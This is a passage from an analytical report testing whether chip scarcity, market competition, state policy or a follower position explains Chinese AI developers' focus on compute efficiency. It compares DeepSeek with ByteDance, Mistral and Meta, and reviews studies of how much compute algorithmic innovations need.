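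He went too far when he attributed every difference between Chinese and American AI, including talent, to compute. According to The Low Down, he told the same investors that DeepSeek was also behind in high-quality labelled data. He first blamed the cost of labelling, then said the bottleneck was time and neither more money nor more chips would help. Blaming a shortage of compute is convenient at a fundraising meeting because it suggests that the investors' money will solve the problem.

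His statements about staff also need checking. In 2024 he said the team behind V2 was entirely local, with nobody who had returned from overseas. Zegart and Johnston found that about a quarter of DeepSeek's contributors had American ties, so he was probably describing a small core team or exaggerating. The claim supported his argument in the same interview that Chinese companies should stop imitating and start inventing.

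### Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai

ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that Chinese companies other than DeepSeek are serious about AGI, although Western observers often treat DeepSeek as the only one. It cites Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai. "First, you build a brain," Zhang says, and then you give it hands and feet so it can act in the world and learn from the results.

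Liang puts these steps in a different order. He expects agents to come first, then models that keep learning after training, then models that develop their own successors, and finally robots. He gives priority to coding agents because DeepSeek already wants each model to help its researchers build the next one. Coding is also what customers pay for.

Zhang's vision suits a company that has received substantial government grants, because robots are a priority of national policy. But Z.ai earns most of its revenue by selling access to language models, so its robots are still mostly a plan. Liang, who competes with Zhang, told his investors that Z.ai's open releases seemed forced, whereas DeepSeek had always wanted to release its models openly.

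Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also talks about AGI. High Capacity, Kyle Chan's newsletter, describes Wu and Liang as exceptions in an industry that discusses AGI less than the American one does. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a belief in much more powerful AI helps Wu justify expensive data centres to shareholders. The company plans to invest in line with that belief. It also kept Qwen4-Max closed, which shows that a company can pursue AGI without committing to open weights.

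Yang Zhilin worked at Google Brain and Meta AI before founding Moonshot. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* translates an interview with him, but the company's models are better evidence of its priorities than its founder's vision. Kimi K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2, and Moonshot charged more for it than any Chinese developer had charged before. These choices suggest that low cost was not Moonshot's main concern. But it could be charging more for the sake of profit as well as progress, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public.

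### What the policy documents ask for

The government's main document on AI adoption is the "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes widespread adoption as the initiative's organising principle. The initiative sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. In its annual work report in March 2026, the government promised to expand the initiative, with faster use of AI agents and large-scale commercial applications in key sectors, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

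Particle.news' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan* reports that China aims to integrate AI into 90% of its economy by 2030. Progress toward this target is hard to check. If a factory counts as having integrated AI once its office staff use a chatbot, China could reach 90% without much effect on production.

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) on 12 March. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) calls the plan a central orienting document. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Chan's testimony to Congress, published by Brookings, says these measures focus particularly on semiconductors.

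Provinces and ministries back such plans with subsidies. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half, and Beijing subsidises customers' access to AI models. The power discount matters little to a company with Nvidia chips. Liang said in 2023 that electricity and maintenance cost about 1% of the hardware price each year, so halving the power bill would save at most 0.5% of that price a year. Even if the true figure were five times as high, the saving would be small. The discount is more useful for Huawei's 910C, which needs almost twice as much electricity as Nvidia's B300 for the same arithmetic. Half-price power roughly offsets the extra electricity cost, so the discounts seem better suited to promoting Chinese chips than to speeding up frontier research.

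The policies differ greatly in how much they constrain a developer:

| Policy | What it means for a developer | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus | Officials want more use of AI | Signal |
| Five-Year Plan | Shows which fields will get support | Signal |
| Cheap power, subsidised model access | Lower costs or more customers | Financial incentive |
| Approval of Nvidia imports | Officials decide how many chips a company may bring in | Binding |
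| Approval of foreign travel | Key staff need permission to leave | Binding |
| Support for open source | Official praise and help for open-source communities | Signal and incentive |

The binding policies concern chips and people, and none requires a company to build a particular kind of model. The same American commission's *China Bulletin* (USCC, 2026) notes that the leadership has pressed developers to use domestic hardware but has not put similar pressure on their training methods.

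Support for open source could also change. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping again promoted open source and described AI as a public good, to an audience that included many developing countries. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that company leaders there reported no government pressure to close their models. But press reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models. Under such restrictions, officials would decide whether those models could be released openly, a decision companies now make themselves.

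### Adoption or general intelligence

Kyle Chan makes the best-known case that Beijing is not racing to AGI. In his Brookings testimony, he says policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves many industries, so China is running several races at once, in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He relies mainly on the 2017 national AI plan and AI Plus. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly interprets the Five-Year Plan as putting broad use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier.

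The Five-Year Plan is also the best evidence for the opposing view. It calls on the country to "explore" development paths for AGI, and Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* says that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and suggests that the planners may not understand what AGI would mean.

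The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), 通用人工智能, literally means "general artificial intelligence". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says that official documents use it for broadly capable AI, which need not equal human intelligence. An official who uses the term could therefore mean one model that serves many factories or a machine that replaces most scientists.

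One good reply to Chan is that China may be seriously pursuing AGI and have chosen adoption as its route. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes how the city exposes AI to real-world problems and argues that this supports China's "march to general AI". Zhang Peng's idea of learning through action is similar. If officials share this theory, they would want wide adoption whether or not they sought AGI, so AI Plus is not evidence against their interest in it.

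But the Wuhan programme is small by frontier standards. CSET put the projected capacity of the city's computing networks at 30 exaflops in 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 30,000 H100s or 12,000 B300s, roughly a third of DeepSeek's estimated compute. That much compute could support useful research on a different path to general AI, but it is too little to compete in training the largest models.

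Plans alone can't settle the dispute, so Beijing's use of scarce resources is a better guide. A government that expected AGI within a few years would want its best developers to have every good chip available, but Beijing kept most of the licensed Nvidia H200s out of the mainland despite the shortage. It evidently cares more about building a domestic chip industry than about training better models this year. Officials did offer some H200s for training, so they consider frontier models at least somewhat important. The policy would also make sense for a government that wants AGI but expects the contest to last decades.

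Beijing has not gathered its researchers and chips in one place either. Liang complained to his investors that China wastes resources by having too many companies build basic models. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between a believer and a sceptic about a Chinese race to AGI. Its conclusion, in *Comprehensive up to date resources*, is that the government has made no national effort to centralise resources, and that excitement about DeepSeek mostly led to new applications, even in air conditioners.

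State money for DeepSeek would be a sign of growing government interest. TMTPost reported in May that a state-backed chip investment fund was due to be a lead investor in DeepSeek's funding round. Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", which may only mean he expected no grants. After the round, 蕃新聞 named Tencent and the battery maker CATL as major investors. State investment would still be weak evidence of a race to AGI, since a chip fund could be more interested in DeepSeek as a customer for Huawei.

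Treating companies and the government as separate actors resolves much of the disagreement. Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* distinguishes technology leaders and researchers, who talk openly about AGI, from policymakers, who don't seem focused on a race. The evidence supports both points. DeepSeek's founder has named the same goal since 2023 and put his own fortune into it, while Beijing has used its strongest powers mainly to promote Chinese chips and keep experts in the country. Export restrictions on the best Chinese models would suggest that officials had come to see frontier capability itself as something to guard.

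## Comparing firms and periods to test the explanations

DeepSeek's founder gave investors three different reasons for saving compute, so even a blunt statement leaves the causes mixed together. Comparisons between companies, countries and periods can separate them better, because the four explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Who should save compute | When the effort should begin | What should follow a change |
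|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Developers with the fewest chips | After the controls of October 2022 | More chips bring larger models and less effort to save. Money alone changes little. |
| Market | Developers with low prices or little capital, in any country | When competition on price begins | More money brings larger models. Saving continues even when chips are plentiful. |
| State direction | Companies that follow official priorities | After plans such as AI Plus (August 2025) | A new policy changes which chips companies use and what they release. |
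| Follower | Anyone behind the frontier, who can skip the leaders' failed experiments | Once a leader shows what is possible | Less access to the leaders' methods and outputs widens the lag. |

State direction makes clearer predictions about open release and Chinese chips than about efficiency, so those are the better tests of it.

### ByteDance and DeepSeek

ByteDance's Seed team has about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, that should be worth a lead of about 11 months. But the two companies differ in much more than chips:

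| | ByteDance Seed | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, end of 2026 (B300 equivalents) | 350,000 | 35,000 |
| Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 | $4 billion | $500 million |
| Revenue per B300 equivalent | about $11,000 | about $14,000 |
| Funding | Income from ByteDance's other businesses | A hedge fund, then investors from June 2026 |
| Main products | Doubao chatbot, image and video models | Language models |
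| Weights of the main models | Closed | Open |
| Accused of distilling American models | No | Yes |

No public test shows an 11-month lead. Epoch AI's index includes no ByteDance models, so the only available comparison is the votes on Arena. ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 was the top-rated Chinese model there in March. By mid-November, the leading Chinese text models came from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, not ByteDance or DeepSeek, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). ByteDance does better in video and images. Its Seedance models ranked sixth and seventh for video, and two weeks later IT之家 listed its Seedream 5.5 as the best Chinese image generator. Seed therefore uses part of its compute for video and image generation, which DeepSeek hardly does.

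ByteDance looks more commercial in its organisation than in its income. TechNode reports that two of the four departments it created in August adapt models to products, one for work and one for chat. But although ByteDance's AI revenue is eight times DeepSeek's, DeepSeek earns slightly more per chip. The comparison is rough, because it compares September's revenue with a projection for December, and because Seed's chips also serve Doubao's free users, who a year ago numbered more than 100 million a day.

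It is harder to tell whether Seed is less efficient, because ByteDance doesn't publish the size or training data of its main models. It did join the 2024 price war, which suggests that competition pushes even a company with many chips to lower its costs. Seed's researchers have also found a possible drawback to the way DeepSeek saves memory. According to a DoNews headline, compressing the key-value cache in blocks makes DeepSeek's models retrieve facts from long texts less reliably at some positions than at others, with differences of up to 40 percentage points. The finding comes from a competitor, but if it holds up, DeepSeek gave up some quality to save memory, which a company short of chips has more reason to do.

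The difference in distillation may matter most. In Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips*, the Seed executive Zhu Wenjia says distillation would be the easiest way to launch a highly capable model within months. Seed decided against it, partly because adding trillions of distilled tokens late in training makes it hard to tell how good the pretraining was. Its managers admit that Seed lags significantly behind OpenAI and Anthropic. ByteDance, which says it doesn't distil, is not visibly ahead of a company that has a tenth of its compute and that Anthropic and US agencies accuse of distilling on a large scale. The follower explanation predicts this result, unlike the view that chips alone determine capability.

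But a shortage of chips also makes distillation more attractive. Seed estimates that leading foreign developers pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic, and that 100 trillion usable synthetic tokens may require generating 1,000 trillion. With a model of V4-Pro's size, the generation alone would take

2 × 49 billion × 1,000 trillion ≈ 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP

or ten times V4-Pro's pretraining. Seed has the chips to attempt something like this. For DeepSeek, an American model's answers would replace computation that it can hardly afford, so scarcity and following are not fully separate causes.

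The two companies' choices about openness also give some support to the scarcity explanation. In The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Dean Ball of OpenAI argues that Chinese companies release their weights partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. ByteDance, which has more chips, keeps its main models closed. But its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly wants proprietary models for other reasons, and Ball's employer competes with open models.

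State direction explains openness poorly, because ByteDance has kept its best models closed despite years of official support for open source. It explains the choice of chips better. ByteDance has pretrained its smaller Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, although it can also rent Nvidia chips abroad. It may have done this to follow official wishes or to protect itself against further American restrictions.

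All of these conclusions rest on two companies. Seed's loss of staff could also have cost it part of a lead.

### Developers outside China

Meta's experience suggests that companies can pursue efficient engineering without a chip shortage. Brendan Burke, the chip analyst in Osmonbekov's article, says US developers initially neglected efficiency, "throwing more compute at an inefficient technique". Meta is the clearest example. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the training of Llama 3.1 at 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek V3 needed on slightly weaker hardware. However, Meta switched to mixtures of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, when it had more chips than ever.

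The wider record contradicts Burke more strongly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3. Seven of them mainly reduce the computing power each training step needs, for example by using 8-bit numbers. Six of the seven came from the United States, one from Britain and none from China. Barnett classifies DeepSeek's latent attention and expert design as architecture, so the count of zero understates China's contribution to saving compute. But developers with plenty of chips clearly worked on saving compute too, often earlier.

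American companies may now be ahead in cost per completed task. In December, 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at an average of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 points at $5.08. In July, Kimi K3 was still slightly cheaper per task than its OpenAI competitor. These figures depend on prices, so OpenAI could be accepting thin margins, and GLM-5.4 may be unusually expensive for a Chinese model. Even so, OpenAI, which has well over ten times Z.ai's revenue, has worked hard to make its models cheap to use.

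Mistral, a Paris start-up, is the opposite case. It has far less money than the American leaders, but US export controls never kept it from buying Nvidia chips. In December 2023 it released Mixtral, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that used about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek's paper on expert design followed a month later. In February 2024 Mistral withheld the weights of its most capable model, Mistral Large, and sold access to it, as Alibaba later did with Qwen4-Max. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) names both companies as open-source start-ups trying to build leading models, and presents efficient design as a way for smaller teams to compete.

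These comparisons support the market explanation most. Limited money was enough to lead Mistral, a French company, to build sparse, open models, and competition alone can push rich American companies to cut costs. Scarce chips can still explain why DeepSeek went further than Mistral in adapting its software to particular hardware. But Mistral is a single case, and because it was also a follower, its record fits the follower explanation almost as well.

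### Before and after the chip controls

Chinese researchers were working on efficiency before the American restrictions. In October 2021, a year before the first controls, Alibaba researchers reported pretraining a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on only 512 chips in ten days. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* traces the company's economical designs to Fire-Flyer, a computing cluster that DeepSeek's parent fund, High-Flyer, built from Nvidia A100s before the US banned their export to China. Liang Wenfeng was paying for those chips with the hedge fund's money, so he had a reason to economise even without the restrictions.

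The controls may have strengthened a habit that already existed. This can't be tested on DeepSeek or Moonshot, because both companies date from 2023 and have no record from before the controls. Anika Somaia, a Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Decoder, says Moonshot built its Mooncake software because it didn't have enough chips. That is plausible, but a start-up in its first years would probably have been short of chips in any country.

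The timing fits state direction less well. In May 2024, 15 months before the AI Plus plan, DeepSeek started the price war and was already releasing its weights, so the plan could have reinforced these practices but did not start them. Official pressure is a more plausible explanation for the more recent work on Huawei's hardware. Yicai Global reports, for instance, that on 26 November 2026 DeepSeek published attention software that reaches up to 98.5% of an Ascend 950's theoretical speed while the model processes its input.

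Model size provides another test. A company that saves compute only to cut its costs would keep its models small, while one that wants progress would use the savings to build larger ones. Training budgets for notable models worldwide have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, which gives a standard for comparison:

| Step | Time between releases | Active parameters | Growth in pretraining compute | Growth at 4.1-fold a year |
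|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 to V4-Pro | 16 months | 37 to 49 billion | 2.9-fold | 6.6-fold |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | 12 months | 32 to 104 billion | 3.3-fold to 6.9-fold | 4.1-fold |

The lower figure for K3 assumes that Moonshot used as much text as it did for K2, and the higher figure assumes that it used as much as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro.

Both companies built larger models as their methods improved, so they used efficiency gains to make progress and not only to lower prices. DeepSeek's models still grew at less than half the usual rate. This slow growth is consistent with the chip shortage DeepSeek complained of when V4 came out, but also with a lack of money, because the company raised its $7.4 billion only two months later. Moonshot kept roughly to the worldwide trend and had venture capital throughout, which supports the market explanation. But nobody outside Moonshot knows how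 many chips it had for either model, so money may have mattered mainly because it paid for rented chips abroad.

ByteDance has the most chips, the most money and the largest plans. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company is training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters. Other reports give a figure of 5 trillion and describe the plan as an early discussion. In either case, a Chinese developer with more resources seems to want a bigger model, as both the scarcity and market explanations predict. But ByteDance also says it will keep making its training systems more efficient, which a strict version of the scarcity explanation would not predict.

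DeepSeek's next large model should be a better test, because the company now has money but still lacks a reliable supply of chips. A much larger model would suggest that capital was the main limit. V4.1-Flash has only a third of V4-Pro's total parameters, but it is too early to conclude much from that. In 2026, licensed imports, rental rules, funding and defences against distillation all changed within months of one another, so even a clear change in DeepSeek's models would have several possible causes.

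### How much compute new methods need

According to the scarcity explanation, too few chips should also slow the discovery of better methods, as well as the training of large models. Barnett tested this using the 36 innovations. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have been possible under a limit on either total operations or hardware speed.

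About half of the methods could still have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips, and about half with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Nine needed almost no computing operations, because they produce the same result faster and can be checked without a full training run. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow rival countries' development of new methods. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that slowing algorithmic progress would probably be worthwhile, so he had no obvious motive to find that limits on compute would fail.

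DeepSeek's own innovations in V3 took more compute to develop than most. By Barnett's estimates, the experiments behind the five innovations used 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total, about a sixth of V3's pretraining compute. At V3's efficiency, DeepSeek's present stock of chips could repeat all of them in five hours. But among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount rose 2.5-fold a year, and on this trend the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. The same chips could perform that much computation in nine hours, or develop a new method in about eight days if there were 20 failures for every success.

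The real total is higher than Barnett's estimate by an unknown amount, because he could count only published experiments. That leaves out failed ideas and most of the later work to check that a method still works in large models. His catalogue also leaves out reinforcement learning, now a large part of research spending, and everything that closed developers keep secret. And it counts each innovation once, whether it improved training by 1% or made modern language models possible.

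Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined that last point in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and reached a conclusion less favorable to developers with few chips. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most saved less than half, and the share saved was the same at every model size. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance and by a factor of 29 at a higher one.

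They then extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023. They estimated that methods had become about 3,360 times as efficient since 2012, and that 88% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which improve efficiency more in larger runs. They infer that developers with more compute have gained more from algorithmic progress than those with less. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the figures depend on a very long extrapolation and do not cover recent advances in reinforcement learning.

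The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An idea can take little compute to find and still help mainly in large training runs. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a tiny amount today. Chinese developers also use Transformers, so they already get that benefit in every run, and the finding of Gundlach and colleagues doesn't add to the disadvantage of their smaller budgets. The greater danger for them is missing the next such idea, because a method that helps only in very large runs can look useless in a small experiment, and a company that can't afford the large run will drop it.

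*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In the version of its model that accounts for the growing amount of compute that frontier experiments need, extra researchers add almost nothing to progress without extra compute. This result depends heavily on that assumption and on rough data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still treats experimental compute as only a possible bottleneck. If the 2025 result holds, China's large supply of researchers can't do much to offset its shortage of chips.

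Compute is also starting to replace researchers. 虎嗅网 reports that an OpenAI researcher now uses AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days each day, up from half a day. A developer that needs its chips to serve customers can't use agents as heavily. Past research supports Barnett's view that export controls did little to stop Chinese companies from inventing new methods, but a shortage of compute may hold them back more from now on.

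### How far the follower explanation goes

Of the 17 methods in DeepSeek V3 that Barnett's table lists, DeepSeek developed five, another Chinese company developed one, and 11 came from outside China. Two of DeepSeek's five build on foreign ideas. DeepSeek confirmed that a training method from OpenAI worked in its own models, and it adapted a way of predicting several tokens at once from a paper by Meta researchers. Barnett thinks the count exaggerates DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

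This only partly supports the follower explanation, since Meta also took most of Llama 3's methods from other organisations. Every developer borrows, including the leaders, but a follower has the further advantage of knowing which expensive approaches have worked.

Similar scores from very different companies are better evidence. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave 54 points each to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and 52 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, while GPT-5.5 led with 60. Xiaomi had released its first models only a year earlier. A newcomer would be unlikely to score close to DeepSeek so quickly if each company's position depended mainly on its own discoveries. Shared methods, hired staff and American models' outputs would all produce similar scores.

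Following the leaders cannot explain everything these companies have done. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", and K3 beat every American model in Arena's votes on web pages. Being behind doesn't explain low prices either. Google and Meta have also trailed the leaders at times, but they didn't need to save chips as DeepSeek and Moonshot did.

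The follower explanation helps explain how Chinese developers with a tenth of the compute stayed within several months of the frontier, especially when they are compared with ByteDance, which progressed more slowly. It is much less useful for explaining why they put so much work into efficiency, which scarce chips and competition explain better. A follower also needs chips to use what it learns. Knowing that a leader succeeded with 200 trillion tokens saves DeepSeek from having to find that out itself, but it would still have to train on six times as much text as it used for V4-Pro.
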